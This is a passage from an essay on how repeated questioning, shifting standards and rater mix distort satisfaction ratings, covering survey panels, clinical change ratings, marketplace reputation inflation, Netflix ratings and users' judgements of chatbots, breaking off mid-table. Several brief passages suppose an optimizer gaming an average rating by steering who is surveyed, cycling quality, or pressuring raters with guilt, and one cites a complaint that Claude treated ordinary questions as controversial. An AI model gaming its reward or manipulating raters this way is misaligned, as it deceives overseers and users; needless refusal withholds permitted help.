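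### Why practice changes the answer

The most popular explanation for the decline is that people may make their lives sound better to a stranger, then become more honest as they come to trust the interviewer, but the evidence is mixed. Chadi (2013), in *The role of interviewer encounters in panel responses on life satisfaction*, found some support, because reported satisfaction rose when an unfamiliar interviewer took over. However, the long decline followed the number of years in the panel, not the number of meetings with one interviewer. Ratings also fell in Britain, where panel members fill in the satisfaction questions themselves. Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024), in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, studied 13 questions on which people are tempted to give a respectable answer, and found that such answers became slightly more common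 over four rounds of an Australian online survey.

People may also learn how they want to use the scale. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people who answered many questions about anxiety applied a stricter standard to the later ones. The questionnaire alone produced this recalibration, which would lower reported anxiety even if people felt just as anxious as before.

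Avoiding the ends of the scale explains more of the Australian results. In their first interview, 19.3% of people gave their lives a 10, but in their tenth only 10.2% did. If that 9.1-point drop came entirely from people moving from 10 to 9, it alone would have lowered the average by 0.09 points, more than half of the total fall. The standard deviation of the answers also shrank by up to 13.8%. This may also help explain Harrison's finding that life events affect Germans' scores less than they used to. If people use a range 14% narrower, an event that once lowered their score by 1 point lowers it by 0.86. Practice could then account for some of the 35% decline, provided that the average respondent had answered more often by 2022 than in 1991.

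Some people may remember their last answer and give it again, a source of error that Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) examine in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*. Australians' ratings moved closer to their own averages over time, as we would expect if people were repeating their answers. But Pennay and colleagues found that across 33 questions about attitudes, people were almost as likely to become less consistent as more consistent. Repeating an old answer also can't explain a falling average. It delays the record of any change, so if a tenant repeats last year's 7, the survey misses both the pleasure of new windows and the fading of that pleasure.

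Finally, answering questions about one's life may change how one feels about it. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* describes how people who reported their moods on a phone became clearer about their emotions over time, however often they were asked. Reflection could also make people less satisfied by bringing neglected problems to mind. Van Landeghem cites a finding that people who take longer over a satisfaction question give lower ratings. However, experienced panel members tend to hurry, so any extra reflection would have to take place between surveys. In *Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study*, Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2024) found that answering too fast was 6 percentage points more common among very experienced members than among those with little experience.

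No single mechanism explains every effect of repeated questioning. Other things being equal, Australian women scored almost 5 points higher on a 100-point mental health scale at their ninth interview than at their first. By comparison, becoming unemployed lowered their score by only 1.7 points. Their life satisfaction, however, hardly changed over the same interviews. They may have felt better or become less ready to report a bad week as a symptom.

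### Sixteen extra surveys

*Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2023) tested how a sudden increase in survey frequency affects people's answers. The experiment used a German online panel that surveyed its members every two months. When the pandemic began, the organizers chose seven eighths of the members at random and invited them to an extra survey every week for 16 weeks. The other 799 members continued as before. The researchers compared the two groups' answers to the regular surveys over a year and a half.

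Of 112 comparisons, five still showed a significant difference after a strict correction for running so many tests. Four were about COVID-19, the main topic of the weekly surveys. In the fifth, the weekly group reported feeling less depressed, by 0.18 points on a 4-point scale. The weekly group's participation was significantly lower in only three of the ten regular rounds from the start of the weekly surveys onwards.

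The effects of repeated questioning were probably real for COVID-19, the topic people kept hearing about, and small or absent elsewhere. Cornesse and colleagues suspect that most of the 21 differences they found before the correction were due to chance, but that seems too dismissive. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, chance would produce about six differences in 112 comparisons. Of the 22 comparisons that used questions mentioning COVID-19, eight showed a difference, when chance would produce about one. Three of the eight came from a single question asked in three rounds, so the eight differences involve six different questions.

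The result on depression is less certain. The weekly group in the main analysis included only people who had answered at least one weekly survey, but the comparison group included members who might have ignored every invitation. If depressed people were less likely to start the weekly surveys, the weekly group would look less depressed even if the surveys had no effect. Everyone in the experiment had also been in the panel for well over a year, so it tested the effect of more questioning on practised respondents rather than the effect of a first survey on newcomers.

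### Several prompts a day

Studies that ask people about their mood on a phone or watch, as the dialysis study did with palmtop computers, give participants as much practice at answering in a week or two as panel members get in years. Stone and colleagues describe 706 American adults who received up to 42 prompts in a week. By the end, they were answering 32% faster, and most of the speedup came within the first nine prompts. Some of this speedup is harmless, because people no longer need to read the question. But in another study, the share of answers that were too fast to be careful rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts.

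People also tend to report stronger feelings, especially negative ones, at the start of a study than later. This makes people in a mood study seem to be getting better, but it makes people in a life satisfaction panel seem to be getting worse, because most of them start near the top of the scale and then give less extreme answers.

*Understanding the Relationship Between Ecological Momentary Assessment Methods, Sensed Behavior, and Responsiveness* (Cook, Walker and colleagues, 2025) combined nine studies in which 454 people received about 146,000 prompts and responded to 80% of them. Between the first and second halves of a study, the variance of people's answers on a 5-point scale fell by 0.36, and careless answers became more common. However, Cook and colleagues counted an answer as careless if it was close to the person's most frequent answer, so someone whose mood was steady would also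 look careless. By contrast, *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* reports very little careless answering, though about one student in six was a potential careless responder.

People generally answer a smaller share of prompts when they receive more of them each day. *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research* reports average response rates of 91% in studies that asked once a day and 77% in those that asked several times. *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health* also found that response rates fell as the number of daily prompts rose, but that the number of questions made no difference. Cook and colleagues, however, found that prompts with more questions got fewer responses. These are all comparisons between studies rather than experiments, and researchers may choose to ask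 more often when their participants are more motivated, which would hide some of the drop in responses.

*Dropout, Attrition, Adherence, and Compliance in Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment Studies* reports that people answered less reliably in longer studies, and that the odds of dropping out were 23% higher for people who had to report on themselves than for comparison groups who did not.

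In-app surveys probably do worse than all of these. Cook and colleagues trained their participants and paid them $20 to $125, whereas an app user loses nothing by closing a pop-up.

### Whom to ask, and how often

A company that surveys its chatbot's users can randomly assign how often each user is surveyed, which national panels rarely do. Wooden and Li suggest assigning some people to every round and others to only a few. The company could survey one random group every month. It could divide a second group into twelfths and survey a different twelfth each month, so that every answer in the first year is that user's first. It would leave a third group unsurveyed.

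The second group shows whether satisfaction is changing, because nobody in it has had practice answering the questions. In Van Landeghem's British data, satisfaction hardly changed from one year to the next when he compared first answers with first answers and fifth with fifth. When he ignored how many interviews people had done, all the satisfaction measures seemed to change significantly between some years.

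By the tenth month, the gap between the monthly group's tenth answers and the second group's first answers reflects both panel conditioning and dropout. To reduce the effect of dropout, the company can keep inviting the second group's respondents and later repeat the comparison with only those who kept replying, as Van Landeghem did with newcomers.

After a year, the company will need a refreshment sample. It should choose people who are new to the survey but have used the chatbot for as long as the others. If it chooses new customers instead, it won't be able to separate the effect of being new to the survey from the effect of being new to the chatbot. It also has to weight the samples, because people who joined at different times had different chances of selection. Sand, Bruch and colleagues (2025) discuss how to do this in *Creating Design Weights for a Panel Survey With Multiple Refreshment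 Samples*.

The group that never receives a survey has no satisfaction scores, so the company has to judge it by other outcomes, such as how many people cancel. Researchers have used outside records to find out whether questioning changes behaviour. Cornesse and colleagues describe a German study in which unemployed people who took part in an employment survey joined more government job programmes than comparable people outside it, and administrative records confirmed the difference. Outside measures can also reveal a drift in reporting. In *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, people reported their physical activity while wearing motion sensors. The gap between their reports and the sensor readings changed over the week with one way of asking but not with another.

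If the monthly group's ratings fall half a point below first-time ratings, but its members cancel no more often than people who never received a survey, the questioning has probably changed their reports more than their satisfaction. If they cancel more often, the surveys may have annoyed them, made them think harder about the chatbot's faults, or reminded them that they were paying for it. The company should count everyone it assigned to each group, including those who ignored the surveys, or the comparison will no longer be random.

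An optimizer rewarded for the average rating should have no control over who receives the survey. If first-time respondents rate half a point higher than repeat respondents, as they do in Germany, then increasing their share of the sample from 20% to 60% raises the average by 0.2 points without making anyone more satisfied.

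## Asking about change instead of level

A yearly survey subtracts last year's rating from this year's to measure whether people are better off. An interviewer can also ask people whether they are more satisfied with their lives than a year ago, less satisfied or about the same. This takes only one interview per person, so the interviewer can ask new people each year, who have had no practice at answering.

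The main advantage of asking about change is that people need only their present standard to answer. As in a then-test, any shift in the scale cancels out. Stretching the scale can make a gain look larger or smaller, but can't turn it into a loss. Suppose the tenant with the new windows remembers last year's feeling correctly. If their standards have risen, they can answer 7 both times and still say they are more satisfied. If their pleasure has faded, they will say "about the same". The question would then separate the two explanations of a flat score, but recall bias can distort this answer too.

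Two level ratings are comparable only if people remember how they used the scale last time, and few do. Köke and Perino (2017), in *For “better” or “worse”*, asked about 800 Germans to recall a life satisfaction rating they had given three months earlier. Forty-three per cent couldn't remember or gave no number, and only 20% got it right. But when the researchers asked another 400 people to judge their earlier situation afresh, 98% gave an answer.

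### How much life events explain

Kaiser and Prati (2025), in *Why you should measure subjective changes*, tested whether reported levels of satisfaction or reported changes in it respond more to life events. They used the British household panel, which included both kinds of question in most years between 1997 and 2009, with levels rated from 1 to 7. They also ran two online studies in Britain, in which people rated the change from −3 (much less satisfied) to +3 (much more satisfied). The table shows how much of the variance in each measure they could explain with income changes and events such as losing a job or having a child.

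| Study | Period | Difference between levels | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British household panel | 1 year | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| Online, 1,006 people | 1 year | 3.2% | 13.4% |
| Online, 640 people | 3 months | 2.4% | 11.9% |

Events explained 4 to 12 times more of the variance in reported changes. Kaiser and Prati also cite earlier British findings that 37% of people whose level rating had not changed said they felt better or worse than a year before. Some had probably shifted by less than one step on a seven-point scale, and others may have changed what they meant by a 5.

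The online results are even more lopsided than they look, because the events explained practically nothing about the differences between levels. Kaiser and Prati used 31 predictors for about 1,000 people, and that many predictors would explain about 3% of the variance even if the outcome were random numbers.

The British panel result may be a little too favourable to reported changes. Nearly 17% of the observations count as "retired", far too many for all of them to have retired that year, so this "event" probably includes everyone already retired. Köke and Perino found in the same panel that people report fewer improvements as they get older. Part of the 6.3% may therefore reflect a difference between older and younger people.

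Random error explains some of the gap between the two measures. In the three-month study, people answered both questions at the start of a survey and again a few minutes later. Their two answers correlated at 0.87 for levels and 0.81 for changes, so a single level rating was slightly more reliable. But subtracting one level rating from another removes much of what stays the same about a person and keeps the errors of both ratings. Kaiser and Prati's figures imply that random error makes up about half the variance of the three-month differences, but only a fifth of the variance of the reported changes. This alone would make events explain about 1.6 times as much of the variance in reported changes as in the differences, but they explain five times as much.

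Mood may add to the error. At the start of each survey, people said whether they were having a typical, good or bad day. Their answers correlated 0.12 with reported changes and 0.17 with levels in the one-year study, and 0.19 and 0.24 in the three-month study. This is only weak evidence that mood distorts level ratings more than reports of change, because people with satisfying lives presumably have more good days.

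People may also infer how they must feel from what has happened to them. Kaiser and Prati find this reasonable, but reply that people could answer level questions in the same way. They also asked about satisfaction before asking about events, so that the survey wouldn't remind people of what had happened. But new parents would have their baby in mind anyway. In the British panel, having a child raised reported change by 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, while level ratings hardly moved. Parents may have been more satisfied but rated their lives more strictly, or they may have given the answer they thought new parents should give.

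### Using change answers to correct level ratings

Suppose a woman rates her life 5 two years in a row, but says in the second year that she is less satisfied than before. If she is right, her 5 now stands for a lower latent satisfaction, so she is rating her life more leniently. In *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, Kaiser (2022) used such reports of change from the British panel to estimate how people's use of the scale had shifted, and to correct for it. Unemployment and widowhood shifted it particularly strongly, but the corrections were generally too small to change the sign or statistical significance of the estimated effects of life events and circumstances.

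Prati and Senik note that answers of "more", "less" or "about the same" don't show how much a scale has changed, so they use numerical ratings of the past in their corrected American series.

Like that series, Kaiser's correction would be wrong if people habitually said that life had improved when it hadn't. In the British panel, the average reported change was +0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, although average level ratings fell slightly from year to year. Either respondents kept raising their standards, or they were too ready to report improvement.

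### The global rating of change in clinics

Health researchers have used change questions, usually called "global ratings of change", for decades. In two trials described in *Responsiveness and minimal important change for the ProFitMap-neck questionnaire*, women with neck and shoulder pain compared their present state with their state before treatment, choosing one of seven answers from "very much worse" to "very much improved". An initiative that sets standards for chronic pain trials recommends this scale as a core outcome measure. Researchers also use global ratings to work out how much a questionnaire score has to change before the difference matters to patients.

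The known fault of these ratings is that they often follow patients' present state more closely than the change. Terluin, Fromy and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of present state bias on minimal important change estimates*, describe this with a formula:

perceived change = q × (S₂ − average S₁) + (1 − q) × (S₂ − S₁)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the patient's states before and after treatment, and q is the strength of the bias, from 0 to 1. At q = 1, patients ignore their actual initial state and compare their current state with a guess at it. Terluin and colleagues assume these guesses are right on average across all patients.

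For example, two patients might both score 6 today, in a group that averaged 5 before treatment. One started at 4 and has gained two points, and the other started at 8 and has lost two. If q is 0.6, the first perceives a change of +1.4 and the second a change of only −0.2, so the second may well tick "no change".

Meyer, Richter and Raspe (2013), in *Agreement between pre-post measures of change and transition ratings*, looked for this bias in 395 patients who spent about three weeks in German rehabilitation clinics. All rated their health on arrival and at discharge. At discharge, a random half also rated how much they had changed, and the rest did a then-test. The change ratings correlated at only 0.37 to 0.48 with the differences between the arrival and discharge ratings. Changes calculated from the then-test correlated with those differences at 0.60 to 0.71.

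If patients gave both states equal weight, their change ratings should correlate about as strongly with the earlier state as with the present one, but with the opposite sign. For sleep, the correlations were −0.15 with the earlier state and 0.31 with the present one. Meyer and colleagues nevertheless consider the bias low, because the earlier state helped predict the change ratings even after they accounted for the present state. This shows that patients remembered something about their earlier state, but not that they gave it enough weight.

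Recalibration could produce the same lopsided correlations. Patients use today's standard for both the change rating and the present rating, but used an older standard for the earlier rating. If some patients had become stricter and others more lenient, their earlier ratings would correlate weakly with their change ratings, even if everyone remembered perfectly. This is unlikely to explain much in Meyer and colleagues' study, where the then-test ratings correlated with the original ratings at 0.68 to 0.82. Recalibration could matter more over a year or longer.

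Some researchers avoid relying on memory by having patients give an overall rating of their mood before and after treatment and subtracting one rating from the other, as in *Responsiveness of PROMIS and Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) Depression Scales*. But patients may again use a different standard for each rating.

Present state bias also weakens an argument about hedonic adaptation. In the British panel, people who lost their jobs rated their level of satisfaction lower that year, and their ratings partly recovered the next year. But in that second year they were still more likely than others to say they had become less satisfied. Köke and Perino infer that adaptation comes from how people report their satisfaction, not from a change in their preferences. Suppose, though, that a man's satisfaction falls from 5 to 3 when he loses his job and recovers to 4 a year later, while the average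 stays at 5. With q at 0.6, he perceives a change of 0.6 × (4 − 5) + 0.4 × (4 − 3) = −0.2 in the second year, so he would report becoming slightly less satisfied even though he had recovered half of what he had lost.

### Adding up answers over several years

Reports of change can add up without an upper limit, so people who never rate their lives above 8 can still say that life has got better ten years in a row. But these answers don't measure the size of each change. Someone who gains 0.2 points in each of two years and then loses 2 will answer "better", "better" and "worse". Counting the answers suggests a net improvement, although the person is 1.6 points worse off.

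Numerical change answers don't add up properly either. In 866 cases in Kaiser and Prati's three-month study, someone reported no change or an improvement in two successive quarters. These answers averaged 0.68 each quarter, or 1.36 in total, but when the same people compared their lives with six months earlier, the average was only 0.85. Selecting people who gave two favourable answers explains some of the shortfall, because their quarterly answers probably included upward errors. People may also use +1 to mean "noticeably better" over whatever period the question covers. The direction of the answers was more dependable, since in 93% of these cases people did not say they were worse off than six months earlier.

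Any shared bias also accumulates when yearly changes are summed. If people overstate each year's change by 0.1 points, ten years of answers will add up to a gain of one point even if nothing has changed.

People also don't use the same standard for every answer in the series. Suppose the tenant leaves a flat in a quiet suburb for the city centre because they want nightlife, and says that their home is better than before. Five years later they want quiet, move back into the same flat, and again say that their home is better. Both answers are true by the standards they had at the time, but they have reported two improvements and are living where they started. A survey can catch some of these cases by also asking people to compare today with five or ten years ago.

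An optimizer could exploit the fact that reports of change don't record its size. Suppose it earns a point each time users say a chatbot has got better and loses a point each time they say it has got worse. If the chatbot's quality drops from 7 to 4 in one step and then climbs back through 5 and 6 to 7, the optimizer loses one point and earns three, and it could repeat the cycle indefinitely without improving the chatbot.

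A single question about change is safer when a company gives a new version to a random half of its users, because a general habit of saying things have improved should affect both halves about equally.

### Choosing between two AI answers

AI developers often avoid rating scales by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. A strict judge and a lenient judge can make the same choice, just as Fabian's two teachers can rank pupils in the same order. People who become stricter about all answers may also still make the same choices as before.

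Developers can turn many such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer version A to version B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where a and b are the two versions' scores. If people prefer A 70% of the time, its score is about 0.85 higher. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. This protects the scores from a general drift in standards, but it also hides general progress. If every chatbot in a comparison improves equally, people will go on preferring each one as often as before.

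To measure progress, a company can save last year's answers and have people compare them with new answers to the same requests. It can also link these comparisons across several years, though this has some of the same problems as adding up responses to questions about change. If people prefer the second version to the first 70% of the time, and the third to the second 70% of the time, the model predicts they will prefer the third to the first about 84% of the time. But if people valued thoroughness in one year and brevity in the next, the prediction could be badly wrong. The company can check it by having people compare the first and third versions directly.

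Even a direct comparison shows only which answer people prefer now. A judge who reads two answers for a minute doesn't know which advice would have worked. Users may also have moved on to harder requests that the chatbot handles less well. And people can prefer this year's answers every time without being more satisfied than last year. Similarly, a tenant who has stopped noticing the new windows would still not want the draughty ones back.

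## Records of ratings on review and recommendation platforms

Online platforms hold millions of dated ratings, often by the same people over several years. On many platforms the average has risen, partly because people seem to have become more lenient, so a rising score can be as misleading as a flat one. The tenant with the new windows and the users of an improving chatbot, by contrast, rated more strictly as things got better.

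Ratings on review and recommendation platforms are harder to interpret than panel surveys because people choose what to rate and whether to rate at all. An average rating can rise because the items have improved, because different people are rating, because people are rating different items, or because people now give the same experience a higher rating.

Suppose a marketplace for freelance work has strict clients, who give an ordinary job 3 stars, and lenient clients, who give it 5. At first the strict clients supply 60% of the ratings, so the average is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. Then many lenient clients join, until the strict ones supply only 20%, and the average rises to 4.6 even though the work is no better and no client has changed their standard.

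The mix can even hide a change of standards in the opposite direction. If every client also became stricter by 0.3 stars, the average would still rise, to 4.3. With w for a group's share of the ratings and r for the average rating it gives, the overall average changes by

Σ(w₂ − w₁)r₁ + Σw₂(r₂ − r₁)

Here the change in mix contributes +0.8 and the changes within groups contribute −0.3. The same calculation works for a change in the items being rated if the groups are types of job. But it can't show whether a change within a group comes from the work itself or from the standard raters use to judge it.

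### Rising ratings in five marketplaces

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose in all five online marketplaces they examined. Two were for freelance work, and the others were for home rentals, short-term rentals of a durable good, and local services. They had the most data on one of the freelance markets, where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. The share of jobs there that received a perfect five stars grew from 33% to 85% in six years.

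The researchers use "reputation inflation" to mean a rise in ratings without a rise in satisfaction. To measure it, they compared star ratings with the comments employers wrote alongside them. They trained a program on early comments to predict the number of stars from the wording, then applied it to later comments. Its predictions estimate how employers would have rated their later satisfaction on the earlier scale. A then-test works in the opposite direction, estimating how people would rate their earlier satisfaction on the current scale.

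Over ten years the actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the predicted average reached only 4.25. More favourable comments therefore account for 0.29 of the 0.90-star rise, and inflation accounts for the remaining 0.61, or about two thirds. Filippas, Horton and Golden put inflation's share at more than 50% in one version of the paper (2019) and at 67.7% in a later one (2020). In the published abstract they attribute "much of" the increase to inflation and give no percentage.

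They regard their estimate of inflation as a minimum, because comments can become inflated too. One employer praised "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". But the estimate may also be too high. Short comments are a noisy guide to satisfaction, and a program trained on them makes predictions that stay close to the average. If the predictions rose only half as much as satisfaction did, the real gain would be 0.58 stars, and inflation would explain just over a third of the rise in ratings.

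Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015, which is strong evidence that employers' rating standards loosened.

A change in who was rating doesn't seem to explain the rise, because ratings went up among both experienced employers and those hiring for the first time. The researchers also ruled out changes in the mix of tasks. The first-time employers can't have grown used to a site they had never used, so they had probably picked up the prevailing standard from other people's ratings or from other sites.

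The mix of raters may matter more for products. Xinxin Li and Lorin Hitt, cited by Filippas and colleagues, found evidence on Amazon that the people who value a product most tend to buy it early. Its average rating then falls as less enthusiastic customers arrive. A company could easily mistake this decline for customers getting bored or more demanding.

### When private ratings became public

Employers on the freelance market often gave good ratings to work they knew was poor. For a time, the platform also asked them whether they would hire the same person again, and told them that workers and other employers would not see the answer. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more.

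The platform later replaced this question with a private rating from 0 to 10. Over nine months the private ratings fell, while the public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly.

In March 2015 the platform began showing each worker's average private rating on their profile. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so that workers couldn't tell who had given which rating. The once-private ratings started to rise, although the tone of the written comments hardly changed. The gap between the actual ratings and the ratings predicted from the comments grew by 0.13 points on average. This change was small, but the gap was still widening, and Filippas and colleagues projected that the average rating would reach the top of the scale in about seven years.

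Because the ratings were anonymous, employers had little reason to fear an angry worker. Filippas and colleagues infer that employers gave higher ratings mainly because they didn't want to harm the worker's prospects. This is plausible, but the platform made the change for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group. The researchers acknowledge that workers may also have started asking for high private ratings.

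None of this requires hedonic adaptation. An employer who publicly gives 4.5 stars to someone they would never hire again has changed what they are willing to report but not their idea of good work, so this isn't quite recalibration. The process is closer to recalibration for employers who join later and learn that five stars means "no complaints".

Filippas and colleagues describe the choice with a simple model. After poor work, an employer gains some satisfaction, b, from rating honestly. A bad rating lowers the worker's future pay by Δw, and the employer feels a fraction c of that loss. The employer gives a good rating anyway if

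b ≤ c × Δw

Suppose half of all workers do good work 80% of the time, the other half do it 20% of the time, and pay equals the chance of good work. If all employers rate honestly, workers with a good rating earn 0.68 and those with a bad one earn 0.32, so the difference in pay, Δw, is 0.36. If nearly all employers give good ratings regardless of the work, a good rating conveys almost no information, and workers who have one earn only 0.50. Δw falls to 0.18, which makes it easier for employers to rate honestly. In this version of the model, inflation therefore slows as it proceeds, and the researchers found that real ratings also rose fastest at first.

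They also argue that a given low score does more harm as it becomes rarer, which pushes raters to inflate their ratings further. This requires a scale with more than two possible ratings. On a five-star scale, for example, four stars can turn from a good rating into a bad one because nearly everyone else has five.

Platforms have tried to make honesty easier by hiding each side's rating until both have submitted one. This prevents revenge ratings, but a bad rating still harms the person rated. Average ratings rose on all five marketplaces even though they prevented tit-for-tat rating. When Airbnb adopted simultaneous ratings, guests and hosts reciprocated less and reviewed more often, according to *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, but researchers detected no effect on market outcomes. The share of five-star ratings fell by only 1.2%.

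Inflated ratings can still help a buyer choose between sellers. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type with more than 95% likelihood. When nearly all ratings are good, a seller with several bad ones stands out. However, being able to compare sellers within a year doesn't mean that this year's average rating can be compared with the average from ten years ago.

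An optimizer rewarded for the average rating could exploit people's reluctance to do harm. It might remind users, just before they rate a driver, that the driver could lose work because of a low score.

### Wine and experienced reviewers

Ratings can become inflated even when people are rating a product rather than a person. In *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, Janssen and Ribar (2025) studied about 5.45 million English-language reviews on Vivino, an app where people rate wines. The average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the ratings predicted from the text stayed at about 3.76. The wish to protect the person being rated therefore cannot be the only cause of inflation.

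Some of the rise may come from comparing obscure wines in 2014 with popular ones in 2020. Janssen and Ribar collected at most the 100 most recent reviews of each wine. For a popular wine, those would nearly all be recent, so the reviews from 2014 must come disproportionately from wines that few people review. Another study they cite found that popular wines tend to score higher on Vivino. The flat predictions count against this explanation only if reviewers' words reflect the difference between such wines, and many reviews mention little more than where people drank the wine and with whom.

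Experts' ratings rose by 0.20 points and other people's by 0.15, although Janssen and Ribar had expected experts to resist inflation because their followers would notice if their standards changed. By contrast, *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, an exploratory study of reviewers on another kind of platform, describes an inverted U in which newcomers seldom inflate their ratings, start to as they learn to return favours, and become more candid again as committed veterans. The two findings may be compatible, because Janssen and Ribar identified experts by measures such as their number of followers, and someone can have many followers without being a committed veteran.

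If reviewers go through these phases, a site's average rating could rise and fall as its members age, even if each new generation of reviewers behaved exactly like the last.

### Netflix ratings from 1999 to 2005

The best-known record of drifting ratings comes from Netflix, which released more than 100 million film ratings for a public competition to predict how people would rate films. About half a million customers had given these ratings, on a scale of one to five stars, between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. Koren (2009) pointed out in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* that the average rating jumped in early 2004, from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6.

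Koren considered several causes. Netflix may have become better at matching people with films, since its recommendations led to 60% of rentals, in which case customers really were more satisfied. Or it may have changed the labels on the stars. If the five-star label had changed from "superb movie" to "loved it", people could give five stars to a film they enjoyed without thinking it a masterpiece. New labels would explain a sudden jump in ratings more easily than gradual progress in recommendations would, though a redesigned website might also have quickly helped people find better films.

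Ratings also rose with a film's age, counted from its first rating in the data. This could happen without any change in standards if the raters or the films being rated changed. People may rent a new film because it is being widely discussed, but someone who rents it five years later has probably picked it out from thousands of others. Bad films may also stop attracting viewers as they age, leaving better films to be rated.

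To make better predictions, Koren allowed for changes in both films and people. Before taking account of personal taste, the predicted rating of film i by person u on day t is

μ + bᵢ + bᵢ(period) + bᵤ + αᵤ × devᵤ(t) + bᵤ(t)

- μ is the average of all ratings.
- bᵢ is how far the film usually scores above or below that average, and bᵢ(period) adjusts this for each period of about ten weeks.
- bᵤ is how generous the person usually is.
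- αᵤ × devᵤ(t) is a slow drift in that generosity. The number devᵤ(t) is the distance in days from the average date of the person's ratings, raised to the power 0.4, with a minus sign for earlier days.
- bᵤ(t) is an adjustment for that person on that single day.

In Koren's example, the average rating is 3.7, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe tends to rate films 0.3 below average. Without drift, Joe's predicted rating of *Titanic* is 3.9. If Joe has since become stricter by 0.2 and is rating everything a further 0.1 lower today, the prediction falls to 3.6.

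Koren also multiplied the film's terms by a factor that varied between people and from day to day. In Prati and Senik's terms, the adjustments to a person's generosity shift the scale, and this factor stretches or compresses it. The table shows how the typical error (root mean squared error, in stars) fell with each addition.

| What can change over time | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 |
| Films' scores | 0.9771 |
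| Also each person's slow drift | 0.9731 |
| Also each person's daily level | 0.9605 |
| Also the stretch of each person's scale | 0.9555 |

A formula that ignored personal taste came close to matching Netflix's own recommender, which had an error of 0.9514. When Koren included tastes and let them also change over time, the error fell to 0.8799, compared with 0.8911 for the same kind of model without changes over time. The improvement is only 1.3%, but that was large for the competition. A version that used ten numbers to describe each person's tastes had a lower error than a basic model that used 200 but ignored time.

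These gains are good evidence that people's baselines change, but not that their standards do. A person's ratings can drift upwards because they have become more lenient, enjoy films more, or choose better ones. A system that only has to predict the next rating doesn't have to distinguish between these causes, so it would adjust for someone's growing boredom with films in the same way as for a stricter standard.

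### Ratings on the same day, and the same item twice

Adjusting for daily changes reduced the error about three times as much as adjusting for slow drift. Koren found that ratings from one account on the same day tend to cluster around a single value. The person's mood could cause this, or a different member of the household could be using the account. Each rating may also influence the next.

An order effect could lead people to mark an ordinary film down after rating a masterpiece, or to stay close to the rating they have just given. Marking it down would spread the day's ratings out, so the clustering suggests that any order effect is mostly a pull towards the previous rating. A platform could distinguish an order effect from a good mood by asking people to rate films in random order. A good mood should raise all the ratings whatever the order, but an order effect would make a film's rating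 depend on which film came before it.

Asking a person to rate the same film again could show how stable their ratings are. Koren's data can't show this because they include only each person's latest rating of a film. Benjamin and colleagues' circles and vignettes give a rough idea of how large the changes are likely to be. The typical movement of 7 points out of 100 between their two surveys would be nearly 0.3 stars on a scale from one to five, which is more than the 2004 jump in the Netflix average. A recommender that follows one customer could wrongly treat such a movement as a change in taste.

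A second rating of a film is also harder to interpret than a second rating of a circle's darkness, because the circle is exactly as dark as before, while a thriller may really be less enjoyable once the viewer knows how it ends.

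## Users' judgements of chatbots over time

Unlike a film, a chatbot can change overnight after its release and keep the same name, so users who complain that one has got worse may be right. Such complaints are common. In November 2026 a technology website asked its readers whether Google's chatbot Gemini had got worse in recent months. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports that over 60% of more than 1,200 voters said yes, just under 20% said no, 14.6% weren't sure, and the rest didn't use it. In July of that year, Grush (2026) complained in *I used to love Claude* that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, increasingly treated ordinary questions as controversial.

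Google may have changed the model or the software around it. But the readers may also have moved on to harder tasks, stopped enjoying the novelty, or raised their standards after using something better. One of them told Walker that Gemini was last competitive in December 2025, and that a rival tool they used every day at work was now far ahead. Gemini may have become worse since then, or the rival may just have improved more.

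Complaints can also become more visible without becoming more justified. If one user in 10,000 posts a complaint each month, growth from 100 million users to a billion raises the monthly total from 10,000 complaints to 100,000. Walker's poll followed online threads about Gemini getting "dumber", so it probably attracted readers with a grievance. It also had no separate answer for people who thought Gemini had improved.

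### When the complaints were right

In August and early September 2025, many users said Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic later confirmed that some had. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Wrongly configured servers corrupted some answers from three models, and a compiler fault affected a fourth model for almost two weeks. In its public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic dates the first problems to 5 August and thanks users for reports that helped engineers find the bugs.

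An average satisfaction score could easily have hidden all this. If a faulty answer lowers a user's rating by 3 points out of 10, the average falls by about half a point when 16% of answers are faulty. When 1% are faulty, it falls by only 0.03, even though the users who got those answers would still be right to complain.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problem users were noticing, too. Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes the company's explanation that this happened partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

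Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March to 7 April | Users said the tool felt less intelligent |
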